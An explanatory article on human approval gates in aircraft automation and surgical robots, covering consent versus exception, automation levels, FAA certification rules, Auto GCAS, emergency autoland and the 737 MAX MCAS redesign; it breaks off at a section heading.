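# Human approval gates in aircraft automation and surgical robots: design, testing and audit

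## What an approval gate is and where aircraft and surgical robots have them

An approval gate is a point where an automated system must wait for a person's consent before it executes a command. The person is the approver, and the command or plan, as the approver sees it, is the proposal. An airliner has an approval gate if it stays at its cruising altitude until a pilot enables the descent, and a surgical robot has one if it does not cut bone until a surgeon has accepted the cutting plan.

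The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a human used to carry out. An approval gate reduces that independence a little, because a person decides whether the machine starts the work.

### The parts of a gate

Every part of an approval gate is easy to see in robots that mill bone to make room for an implant. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) describes how the surgeon validates a plan made before the operation and then performs registration, which means aligning that plan with the patient's anatomy. The robot then removes the bone as a programmed sequence while the surgeon supervises.

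Every gate has a command that triggers it. Here, that command is the one to start cutting. The surgeon can load, rotate and redraw plans without triggering the gate, because none of these actions touches the patient.

The proposal is the plan on the screen, which represents the command but may not match it. If the registration is off, a plan that looks good will send the cutter to the wrong place, and a surgeon who studies only the plan will not notice.

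The surgeon approves the plan and can compare it with the images and with the patient on the table. This matters because an approver who has nothing to compare a proposal with has no grounds for refusing it.

A person may consent with a single button press or continuously, by holding an enabling control. This is a pedal, trigger or button that the person must hold for the machine to keep moving or cutting, so letting go withdraws consent.

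Gates also differ in what the approver can still stop or undo afterwards, so a wrong approval may do much more harm at one gate than at another that looks similar on paper. A surgeon can halt a milling robot partway through but cannot restore the bone it has already removed. Pilots who consent to a descent too early can usually level off and climb again, though this uses extra fuel.

### Autopilot, flight management system and mode panel

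An autopilot moves the aircraft's controls in the pilot's place. At its simplest, it steadies the aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw. A pilot can also direct it to hold or change a heading, altitude or speed, or to capture and follow a navigation path. Pilots enter these short-term directions on the mode control panel, which is almost always at the top centre of the instrument panel.

The flight management system is the cockpit computer that holds the route and can steer the autopilot along it. Pilots program it mainly by typing into a separate unit with a small screen. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA guideline for designers, buyers and pilots of automated aircraft, remarked that aircraft of the time were often easier to control than to manage. Reprogramming the route was so cumbersome that pilots often switched to a simpler level of automation.

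When a pilot dials a new heading into the mode panel, the autopilot turns the aircraft on the pilot's own command, so there is no proposal to approve. An approval gate is useful in the flight management system, which may act on instructions that someone typed in hours earlier. The gate can come when the aircraft starts a new phase of flight or when a pilot reviews a draft route before the computer adopts it.

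Warning devices also fall outside the definition, because they cannot act and so have no command for a gate to hold back. The ground-proximity warnings that Billings described, for example, alerted the pilots to a hazard and left the avoiding manoeuvre to them.

### Consent and exception

Billings named two ways of supervising a machine that can act. In one of them, management by consent, the automation acts only after explicit human approval. The pilots set goals and the automation pursues them on its own, but the pilots must agree before it begins each new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. His example was the Airbus A320, which would not start a programmed descent from cruise until the pilot took an action to enable it. He knew of no earlier case in aircraft automation.

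Under management by exception, the automation acts on its own unless a person stops it. Billings observed that a flight management system would fly an entire programmed mission this way, with the pilots stepping in only to change its goals. They did so fairly often, because air traffic control kept revising the route, mostly during descent. Each change took effect only once the pilots had entered and enabled it. The same computer could therefore carry out the existing plan by exception and changes to it by consent, so it is better to apply the two labels to particular commands than to whole aircraft.

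In practice, the two arrangements differ in what happens when the pilots don't respond. If both pilots are busy with a radio call when the aircraft reaches the point where it should descend, it stays level under consent and descends under exception. Neither outcome is safe in itself, because staying high for too long also causes a problem, though usually one that develops more slowly.

An approval gate requires somebody to approve an action before it happens, so an off switch alone is not one. Billings also noted that one could stretch the idea of consent to cover the yaw damper, a device that suppresses side-to-side swinging, since pilots of older aircraft could switch it off. But if being able to switch automation off counted as consent, nearly all automation would operate by consent, and there would be no contrast with operation by exception.

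Billings placed autonomous operation, which requires no attention or management from the pilots, at the far end. The A320's flight controls limited bank angle and angle of attack at all times, and pilots could exceed those limits only by turning off parts of the control computers or by flying below the speeds and heights at which the protection cut out. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 rearranged its own systems after some equipment failures. Neither function required approval, so a cockpit with a gate at the top of descent could still contain a lot of automation that acted without one.

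Billings argued for consent because it keeps pilots involved and aware of what the automation is about to do, and gives them a chance to intervene if the timing is wrong. He drew on long experience of cockpits but reported no trial comparing consent with exception. He called consent an attractive option that deserved further exploration, which seems reasonable given his evidence.

### The ten-level scale

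The same distinction appears in an older and more famous scheme, the ten levels of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). The report was about remotely controlled underwater vehicles, but the levels have since been applied in many other fields. Later writers usually reproduce them as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
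| 1 | Nothing: the person makes every decision |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Offers a few alternatives |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it determines that it should |
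| 10 | Decides and acts entirely on its own |

An approval gate belongs at level 5 of the scale, management by consent, where the system does not act on a proposal until someone approves it. At level 6, management by exception with a time limit, the system carries out the proposal when the time runs out unless someone vetoes it. A designer could turn level 5 into level 6 by adding a timer to the approval screen, and the system would then carry out proposals that the approver had not read.

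The scale is useful for naming this boundary, but its wider usefulness is disputed. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls it "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to computer control implies that more of one must mean less of the other. The paper puts the two on separate axes and recommends designs that score high on both. A bone-milling robot is one example. It is highly automated because it does the cutting by itself, but the surgeon still has a lot of control because the robot cannot start cutting until the surgeon has accepted the plan.

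Another difficulty is that the same level number can mean different things on different scales. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, compared Sheridan's levels with Endsley and Kaber's 1999 ten-level scale and found that Sheridan's level 3 resembles level 7 on the other. They preferred a later refinement, which records how much the machine does at each of four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. In that scheme, "implement after human consent" is a low level of automation at the last stage.

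The four stages are more useful than the ten levels for judging a gate, because two gates at level 5 can differ in what the approver does before the last stage. The machine may gather all the information, interpret it and pick the action before the approver sees anything. Or the approver may work through the problem alongside the machine and already know what the proposal should be.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels-of-automation frameworks help in designing highly automated systems at all. Even if these frameworks do help, a level number is a poor substitute for a description of the gate.

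### Robots the surgeon steers and robots that execute a plan

Most surgical robots have no approval gate in the sense used here, because they act only as the surgeon directs them at that moment. In the best-known, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, the surgeon controls the instruments throughout and the robot performs no task automatically. The surgeon's hand movement is itself the command, as is a pilot's dialling of a heading. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) reports that almost 7,000 da Vinci systems had been installed worldwide and used in more than 10 million procedures.

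By contrast, Think Surgical's TSolution One uses software to design a procedure for the individual patient's hip or knee. The surgeon can reject this proposal before the robot starts milling the bone, and watches the monitor and the cutting tool while it mills.

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots after screening 37,981 records from US Food and Drug Administration databases, in searches that ended in December 2023. The researchers graded each robot on their own five-level scale of autonomy.

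| Level on the Lee scale | Meaning | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot assistance, under continuous surgeon control | 42 |
| 2 | Task autonomy: preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy: generates a patient-specific strategy | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | High and full autonomy | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 were the TSolution One, the Mona Lisa 2.0 prostate biopsy system, and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles for transplant. Level 2 included the AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once the treatment map is complete.

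These figures count products, not the operations each robot performs, so a steered system with thousands of units in hospitals counts the same as a rarely used one. Still, seven robots out of 49 is enough to call the FDA's terminology into question. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", to emphasise that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That description fits the da Vinci but is hard to reconcile with a machine that mills bone while the surgeon watches.

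Lee and colleagues write that current Level 2 and Level 3 robots reduce risk by requiring the surgeon to review and decide what the robot should execute. This is the clearest general statement that the gate exists and that the safety case depends on it, but it is a little too general. Their summary of the Level 2 robots includes the Senhance, which has automated camera control, and the TMINI, a handheld tool that compensates for the movement of the surgeon's hand. Nobody approves each of these small corrections, although with the TMINI the surgeon can approve the surgical plan behind them.

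The level is also not very informative, because articles that agree on what a robot does can rate it differently. Lee and colleagues place the TSolution One, a bone-milling robot, at Level 3, which they reserve for robots that generate a strategy for the individual patient. In a perspective article, Gumbs and colleagues place active bone milling at level 4 of a six-level scale, giving most weight to the fact that a machine rather than a human hand alters the tissue. By that test they also put laser eye surgery at level 4, and they regard the cardiac pacemaker as effectively level 5, since it senses, decides and acts for years without a clinician in the loop.

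A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which Nagy and Haidegger summarise, avoids the problem by splitting autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring it. With the TSolution One, software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the execution. The gate lies between selection and execution, whether one calls the robot level 3 or level 4.

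### Automation bias and habituation

An approval gate can work exactly as designed and still stop nothing if the approver says yes to everything. Two well-known tendencies make approvers more likely to do this.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. A surgeon with this bias may look closely at the plan without ever comparing it with the patient. Mosier and colleagues write that fully automated checklists and procedures reduce workload and time, and sometimes improve accuracy, but may also foster complacency and automation bias, so that people are unlikely to catch the automation's errors. Good performance makes the problem worse. Billings reported from incident data that pilots had come to use warning devices as their primary alert after long periods of dependable service, although the devices were meant as a second line of defence.

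Habituation is a gradual loss of attention to a prompt that a person nearly always answers the same way. A habituated approver may not particularly trust the machine, but after several hundred correct proposals they press the button before reading the screen. More evidence on the display may help an approver with automation bias, but it does little for one who has stopped looking.

Billings gave a similar warning in 1991. He wrote that consent must be informed and that nobody yet knew how to keep it from becoming "perfunctory". He also doubted that designers could fix inattention by giving pilots more to do. He wrote that pilots resent tasks whose only purpose is to prove that they are still present, and that they find ways around them. A task holds their attention only if it matters to the flight and they believe that it does.

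## Deciding which commands need human approval

A person who has to approve every command soon stops reading the requests, so the designer has to choose the few commands that need approval. The designer starts by listing what the machine can do and ends by roughly estimating whether asking a person first does more good than harm.

### Listing and rating the commands

The list should include every command that changes something outside the computer, even if nobody currently sees a proposal for it. For a flight management system, this includes "start the descent", "adopt the new route" and, less obviously, a speed change that follows automatically from the new route. Leaving out the speed change lowers the gate's coverage, which is the share of consequential commands that pass through the gate.

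Some commands need splitting before anyone can rate them. A robot's software may treat moving the arm into position and lowering the cutter into bone as a single step. Only the cut is permanent, so it needs a gate much more than the arm movement does.

The designer then rates each command on five points.

| Rating | Question to ask | What favours a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad is the result if the command is wrong? | Serious harm |
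| Reversibility | Can anyone undo it, and at what cost? | Permanent or costly effects |
| Time available | How long can the command wait before waiting does harm? | Minutes rather than seconds |
| Frequency | How often would the approver see the prompt? | Rare prompts |
| Approver's knowledge | Can the approver know something the machine does not? | Independent evidence |

Designers can easily overlook what the approver knows, because it concerns the person and not the command. A pilot may have just heard a controller change the clearance, and a surgeon can see that the drill guide is pointing at the wrong part of the knee. If the approver has only the machine's sensor reading, designers need to provide another source of information before they improve the approval button.

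A high severity rating doesn't necessarily mean that a command needs human approval either. Some of the most dangerous commands in aviation go ahead without anyone's approval because of time constraints.

### Severity in aviation and medical rules

Designers can use the severity scale from the system safety assessment that aircraft manufacturers already carry out to identify the risks in an aircraft's systems and show that the systems meet safety requirements. In the United States, the main rule for airliners and other transport-category aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended this rule with effect from 26 September 2024 and added the severity classes to the regulations.

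| Failure condition | Effect | How rare it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant reduction in safety margins or a significant increase in crew workload, for example | Remote: not expected on every aeroplane of a type, but possible several times across a number of them |
| Hazardous | A large reduction in safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a relatively small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote: possible a few times in the life of all aeroplanes of the type |
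| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable: not expected in the life of all aeroplanes of the type, and never the result of a single failure |

The rule classifies failures, so it does not determine which commands need approval. Equipment that is working perfectly can propose a wrong command, as when a pilot types in the wrong waypoint and the computer plots an accurate route to it. A designer can still use the rule's scale by asking which class the outcome would fall into if the machine carried out the wrong command exactly.

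The scale also shows how little an approval gate can do for unreliable equipment. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), an FAA-sponsored study of light aircraft, gives the accepted limits for hazardous failures as one in 100,000 flight hours for the smallest class of aeroplane and one in 10 million for the class closest to airliners. If equipment only just met the first limit, an approver would have to catch 99 of every 100 errors to bring it to the second, and catching half of them would only halve the failure rate.

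Two other provisions affect which commands should need approval. Section 25.1309(c) requires systems to give the crew timely information about unsafe operating conditions, and it requires controls to be designed to minimise crew errors. This includes approval buttons, so one that pilots could easily press by accident would be a problem under the same rule. Section 25.671(f) requires flight control systems with several modes to alert the crew whenever the aeroplane enters a mode that significantly changes or degrades its normal handling, but it does not require the crew to approve the mode change.

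Manufacturers of surgical robots work to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Unlike the aviation rule, it sets no general limits, so each manufacturer must decide and justify what level of risk is acceptable. It does rank the ways to reduce risk, with inherently safe design first, protective measures in the device second, and information and training for users last.

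Under that order, if a manufacturer can physically stop a cutter from reaching a nerve, it should do so before it asks a surgeon to notice that the plan runs through the nerve. The standard also requires manufacturers to check whether a safety measure introduces new risks. An approval gate can introduce one by keeping the patient under anaesthetic longer while the surgeon reviews the screen.

### A test for a worthwhile gate

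The ratings say which commands are candidates. Whether a gate is worth having depends on how its benefits compare with its costs, and one can write the comparison as an inequality. A gate is worthwhile if

p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·L

Here p is the chance that a proposal is wrong, d is the catch rate (the share of wrong proposals that the approver refuses or corrects), and H is the harm avoided by each catch. The loss from the delay, which affects every proposal, is c. The false refusal rate f is the share of correct proposals that the approver refuses, and L is the loss from each of those refusals. H, c and L have to be in the same unit, such as money, minutes or a measure of injury.

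Suppose, for illustration, that one proposal in a thousand is wrong (p = 0.001) and that a wrong one does 1,000 units of harm. Suppose also that each review does 0.1 units of harm, and that the approver refuses 1% of correct proposals, with each of those refusals doing 10 units. The right-hand side is then 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 10, or about 0.2.

If the approver catches half of the wrong proposals, the left-hand side is 0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 0.5, and the gate is worth having. If the approver catches only a tenth of them, it is 0.1, and the gate does more harm than good. The break-even catch rate is about 0.2. Both cases have the same machine, command and screen and differ only in the approver's attention, which is a good reason to take d from measured catch rates rather than the designer's hopes.

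Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but the manufacturer improves the machine until only one proposal in 10,000 is wrong. Even a perfect approver would then save only 0.1 units per proposal on average, which is less than the 0.2 units lost to reviewing it. A gate that was justified when the machine was new may therefore stop being justified as the machine improves, unless the harm from an error is larger or the loss from each review is smaller.

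If an approver refuses at random, d equals f. With the values above, each refusal then gains about 1 unit on average from stopping a wrong proposal and loses about 10 from stopping a correct one. Random refusal helps only when proposals are so bad that the machine should not be allowed to make them. The fifth rating matters so much because a gate needs an approver who can tell good proposals from bad ones.

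Each of the five ratings affects the inequality. Severity and reversibility set H, since catching a mistake saves little if somebody could easily have undone it. Time available affects c and L, which can both become enormous in an emergency. The approver's knowledge limits d. Frequency matters because approvers become habituated as prompts multiply, which lowers d. Without habituation, frequency would have no effect, because doubling the number of proposals doubles both sides. The FAA also warns designers against too many protections.

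The formula has some weaknesses. Nobody knows p for a machine that has barely entered service, and people disagree about how to weigh a death against a delay. An average catch rate can also mislead, because approvers may spot glaring mistakes and miss the subtle ones that do the most damage. The designer should therefore use the catch rate for the errors that would cause H. The inequality also compares a gate only with no gate, so it does not show whether spending the same money on a better sensor would do more good.

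### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The clearest case against prior approval is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force fits to F-16 fighters. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

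The system predicts the aircraft's path over a digital map of the terrain and compares it with the path of an escape manoeuvre. According to *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a NASA briefing (Skoog, 2009), an autopilot takes over at the last instant, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

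Earlier systems only gave warnings. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that false alarms wore down pilots' trust, and that even a pilot who trusted the warning might not recognise it in time or might fly the wrong escape. A disoriented or unconscious pilot could not respond at all. A prompt would not have helped the trainee described in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit), who lost consciousness under high g-forces in an F-16 before the system pulled the aircraft up without him.

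The inequality implies that an approval gate would work badly here. An unconscious pilot can't answer the prompt, and an unanswered prompt has the same effect as a refusal. The false refusal rate is therefore close to 1 in the emergencies for which the system exists, and each false refusal means losing a pilot and an aircraft.

The designers protected the pilot's authority through timing instead. Skoog lists three criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. Ranking collision prevention last makes sense because pilots can switch the collision avoidance system off, as Lyons and colleagues point out, and it can't prevent collisions when it is off.

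To find when the system should act, researchers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up manually when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. From the results, the researchers derived a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop regarding a recovery as premature and when the hardest possible recovery would only just clear the ground. The system has to act within that time. A pilot who was conscious and aware of the ground would normally have pulled up by then, so human approval would usually add little.

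The pilot does get some notice of a recovery. As it approaches, two arrowheads move towards each other on the head-up display, which projects information in front of the pilot's eyes. The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed said this helped them anticipate the system, but the researchers worried that pilots might use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

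The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Although the count comes from one of the system's developers, it is strong evidence that acting without the pilot's consent can be right. The system is still in use, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades.

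Sources disagree about whether the pilot can stop a recovery once it has begun. EAA's *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (2018) reports that the system locks the pilot's controls until the aircraft is clear. A sponsored article, Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), mentions a pilot override. The system's history may partly explain the disagreement. According to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, the early test team let pilots override every recovery because pilots insisted on having the final say. The team changed its mind after tests in which even a slight push in the wrong direction took the aircraft through the minimum safe height. A stop control is dangerous if a disoriented pilot is likely to use it by mistake.

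Civil regulators would probably strike a different balance. LeClair and colleagues propose a version for light aircraft that would also act without human intervention, but they require a disconnect that immediately returns manual control. To assess whether the system would create more danger than it removed, they use the risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. A ratio below 1 means that the system helps overall. The risk with the system has to include collisions that the system causes. They suggest limiting dangerous false activations to one per 10,000 flight hours near airports and one per 100,000 en route.

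They do not consider a low ratio quite enough. They add that it would be wrong to accept a system that sometimes avoided the terrain if an average pilot would have avoided it more often at that same moment. This is a useful standard for any command that a designer wants to exempt from approval. The designer should compare the system with what a real person could do in the time left, not with an ideal pilot who has time to think.

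### Emergency autoland

Garmin's Autoland can fly a small aircraft to an airport and land it with nobody at the controls. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot doesn't interact with the aircraft for a certain time, or if the cabin loses pressure. It then picks an airport, broadcasts radio messages, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

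King Air Magazine notes that the button has a hinged guard to prevent accidental presses. A passenger who presses it is reporting that the pilot can't fly, not meaningfully approving a flight plan, since most passengers couldn't judge one. The automatic start is for cases where nobody is able to make that report.

In some situations, Autoland takes over only after milder interventions. AOPA's *Hands Off* describes how the aircraft's stability system first nudges the controls when the aircraft banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly. If the pilot resists for some time, the autopilot levels the aircraft, and if nobody turns the autopilot off, Autoland begins. A pilot can cancel Autoland with the autopilot button or the red disconnect button on the yoke. A message then explains how to restart it, in case a passenger cancelled it by mistake.

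This is management by exception with an unusually long warning, and the pilot can usually cancel the automatic action. The designers treat a long silence as evidence that the pilot is incapacitated. That inference is reasonable but can be wrong, and a loss of cabin pressure is even weaker evidence of incapacitation.

The system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. AIN quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that both pilots put on their oxygen masks at once and that the system engaged automatically. It selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and landed safely.

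The operator said both pilots were conscious throughout and chose to leave the system on while they monitored it. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. Meanwhile, the aircraft falsely broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, and the tower controller cleared it to land on any runway without knowing whether anyone on board could hear. Another pilot in the area heard a voice, apparently through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure.

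Nobody approved the landing before the system engaged, but the pilots could have cancelled it and say they decided not to. This was therefore a success for the exception approach. However, one safe landing is little evidence of how often the system would engage wrongly or fail. Also, if pilots can only accept or cancel everything, one who wants to keep the automatic flying but correct the radio message has no good option.

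### The 737 MAX and an assumed response

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System on Boeing's 737 MAX, also acted without approval, with disastrous results. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the aircraft appeared to be flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at such angles.

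The original MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. It did not alert the pilots when it acted, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. If the sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down unnecessarily, and do so again after the pilots corrected it. Two aircraft crashed this way, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people.

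In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on pilots as a safeguard, assuming they would recognise the unwanted movement within seconds, counter it with the trim switches and, if necessary, cut off power to the stabiliser motor. But the faulty sensor also set off other warnings, so the crews had to work out what was happening with little time and much less information than the engineers had. The pilots were in effect supervising the system by exception, although many of them did not know it existed.

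The redesign that the FAA approved in 2020 limits what MCAS can do, without adding an approval gate. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and it can no longer move the stabiliser so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the control column. Regulators also required new pilot training. In terms of the inequality, Boeing reduced the chance of a wrong command and the harm from each one, and relied less on the pilots to catch it.

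That was probably better than adding an approval gate. A crew close to a stall has little time to study a prompt, and if the prompt relied on data from the same faulty sensor, the crew might well have approved the command. LeClair and colleagues draw a broader lesson from the MAX for their own system. They argue that designers must show that a safety device prevents accidents and also look for accidents it could cause on otherwise safe flights.

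### Consent, exception and the moment to step in

In a survey of 206 airline pilots about consent, exception and full automation, respondents strongly preferred consent, most often giving control as their reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. This fits the inequality, since interruptions disrupt a busy pilot more and approval can prevent less harm when the task is minor.

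The survey measured what pilots prefer and remember, not how well they perform under each arrangement. It gives some reason for caution about management by exception. Automation had surprised 78.2% of respondents at some point, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both.

Management by exception also requires somebody to judge when to intervene, which can be harder than approving a proposal. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this in air traffic control. Planners at the time wanted to let aircraft choose their own routes and keep clear of one another, with controllers stepping in only when something went wrong. The researchers gathered four controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot around a mock radar picture and gave them the proposed rules and a series of incidents to resolve.

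In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after announcing a climb, as two streams of traffic were about to cross. One controller suggested taking direct control of all the incoming aircraft, but others objected that this would cause a scramble. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controllers with messages. If they took control of only the leading aircraft, it was unclear what the ones behind would do. A general warning was not much use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one participant asked whether they had to do anything.

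Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Controllers who step in early don't yet have enough evidence to justify the disruption and may have to take over many aircraft, but waiting for better evidence leaves them less time to use it. They may not learn the right moment from experience, because a controller who intervenes early never finds out whether the problem would have resolved itself.

This small exploratory study did not compare management by consent with management by exception. Its participants could discuss the problem for as long as they liked and still did not agree, which if anything makes the result more striking. But air traffic control involves many independent aircraft, and a pilot watching one autopilot faces a simpler version of the problem.

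Dekker and Woods think an alarm that calls the supervisor at a fixed threshold doesn't remove the difficulty, because designers typically set the threshold too early or too late. They would prefer the machine to show continuously how hard it is working to keep things within limits, so that a person can look into a growing problem before having to take over. They did not test this proposal in the experiment.

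For each command without an approval gate, the designer should record in the command list who can stop it, what evidence would justify stopping it, and the last moment at which stopping it would still help.

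## Building the gate in a cockpit

An approval gate in a cockpit is usually small, such as an extra key to press, a number to reset or a cover to lift. The certification rules largely leave the choice to the manufacturer, which must show that pilots can notice and correct their own mistakes. An approval step is one accepted way to help them do that.

### The rules on crew error

The main US rule is section 25.1302 of title 14 of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, which covers equipment that airliner pilots use from their normal seats. Pilots must have the controls and information their tasks require, in a clear form that suits the urgency and frequency of those tasks. If safety depends on it, they must also be able to see what their actions have done. The equipment must behave predictably and let the crew intervene.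 It must also help the crew manage reasonably expected errors in service, "to the extent practicable". This last requirement excludes sabotage, recklessness, actions under duress and poor manual flying.

The FAA justified the change in its final rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), on the grounds that crew performance and error were significant factors in most accidents involving airliners and similar aeroplanes, and that design could contribute to those errors. The European regulator had already adopted equivalent requirements in 2006. Nobody who commented on the US proposal opposed it, but the aircraft maker Cessna warned that the criteria were highly subjective and that different offices would interpret them differently. The FAA replied that the differences came from having no criteria. Cessna's concern is valid for approval gates, because two competent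 engineers could read section 25.1302 and disagree about whether a particular command needs a confirmation step.

The FAA gives more specific advice in AC 25.1302-1, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply but is not mandatory. In paragraph 5-6, the FAA recommends that automated systems let the crew review commands and confirm that they are accurate before activating them. It considers this particularly important for automation because the inputs can be complex. It also recommends that preparing a new task, such as a new flight path, not interfere with the task in progress or be easy to confuse with it.

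Paragraph 5-7 deals with errors that pilots will make anyway. The design can help them detect an error or recover from it. It can make the effects obvious and leave the aircraft able to continue safely. It can discourage the error with switch guards, confirmation steps or interlocks, which block an action until another condition is met. Or the system's logic can prevent the error from having any effect. For irreversible errors that could affect safety, the FAA accepts guards, interlocks and multiple confirmations.

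The FAA also warns that too many protections against one error can stop pilots from using their judgement in a situation the manufacturer did not foresee. It adds that crews may work around protections that become a daily nuisance. In its nearly identical guidance, the European regulator EASA expects crews to find "well-intentioned and inventive means" of doing so.

EASA adds that its list of methods is roughly in order of preference, with detection and recovery first and guards and confirmations later. The medical device standard ISO 14971 instead puts removing the hazard through design first. EASA probably chose its order because pilots keep more freedom when they can correct a mistake than when the equipment obstructs them. It writes that it does not intend the rule to reduce the crew's authority to act on their best judgement. Both regulators mention an undo function as a good result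 of the rule, so a designer who proposes an approval gate should be ready to explain why an undo button would not be enough.

### The rule on autopilots

A separate rule, section 25.1329, covers the flight guidance system. The system includes the autopilot, the automatic thrust control and the flight director, which shows pilots the pitch and bank to fly. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) amended the standards to address vulnerabilities in these systems.

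Much of the eCFR's *Flight guidance system* rule concerns what pilots can do after they consent to automatic flying. It requires each pilot to have a control on his or her own control wheel for quickly disengaging the autopilot, and another on the thrust levers for the automatic thrust. Pilots can therefore withdraw consent at any time without looking for the button they used to give it. The autopilot must also not create a hazard if a pilot pushes against it, and both pilots must get a visible and audible warning when it disengages.

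The system must also show its current mode and any armed modes, which engage when certain conditions are met. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication, because it shows only what a pilot selected. The autopilot may not have entered that mode, or may have switched to another since.

In *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the FAA recommends showing active and armed modes in different places and colours, and marking a mode change with a box that flashes for about ten seconds. It also acknowledges that, in service, such labels have sometimes been too unclear or too easy to miss, especially when pilots were busy. This is a problem for any gate that confirms approval only with a new word at the top of a display.

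### The draft route

On most airliners, pilots change the route by editing a draft copy, which Boeing calls a modified route and Airbus calls a temporary flight plan. The aircraft follows the active route until a pilot presses the EXEC key on a Boeing or selects INSERT on an Airbus. Selecting ERASE discards the draft.

The pilots see the proposed route as a list of waypoints on the flight management system's screen and as a line on the navigation map. On a typical Boeing, the active route is a solid magenta line and the proposed route is a dashed white one. On a typical Airbus, the active route is solid green and the proposed route is dashed yellow. These differences follow the FAA's advice about not confusing a new flight path with the current one.

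Either pilot can approve the draft, and the computer cannot detect whether the other has looked at it, so airline procedures usually have one pilot make the change and the other check it before anyone presses the key.

A human has to do the check because, as the FAA points out, equipment often cannot determine what the crew intends. A flight management system can reject a waypoint that is not in its database, but it will accept a real waypoint in the wrong place. The FAA also recommends letting pilots enter a clearance in the order controllers give it. It criticizes some flight management systems for using different latitude and longitude formats on different pages, and says errors may follow if the format also differs from the one on common paper charts. Such differences make a draft harder to type and check.

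The circular describes the temporary flight plan both as a way to detect errors and as an example of a confirmation that discourages irreversible ones. The first description fits better, because pilots can usually reverse a route change by re-entering the old route. However, the aircraft follows the wrong route until they notice the problem and do so. Over flat country that may waste a little fuel, but among mountains it can be fatal, as it was near Cali, Colombia, in 1995.

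### One route change, key by key

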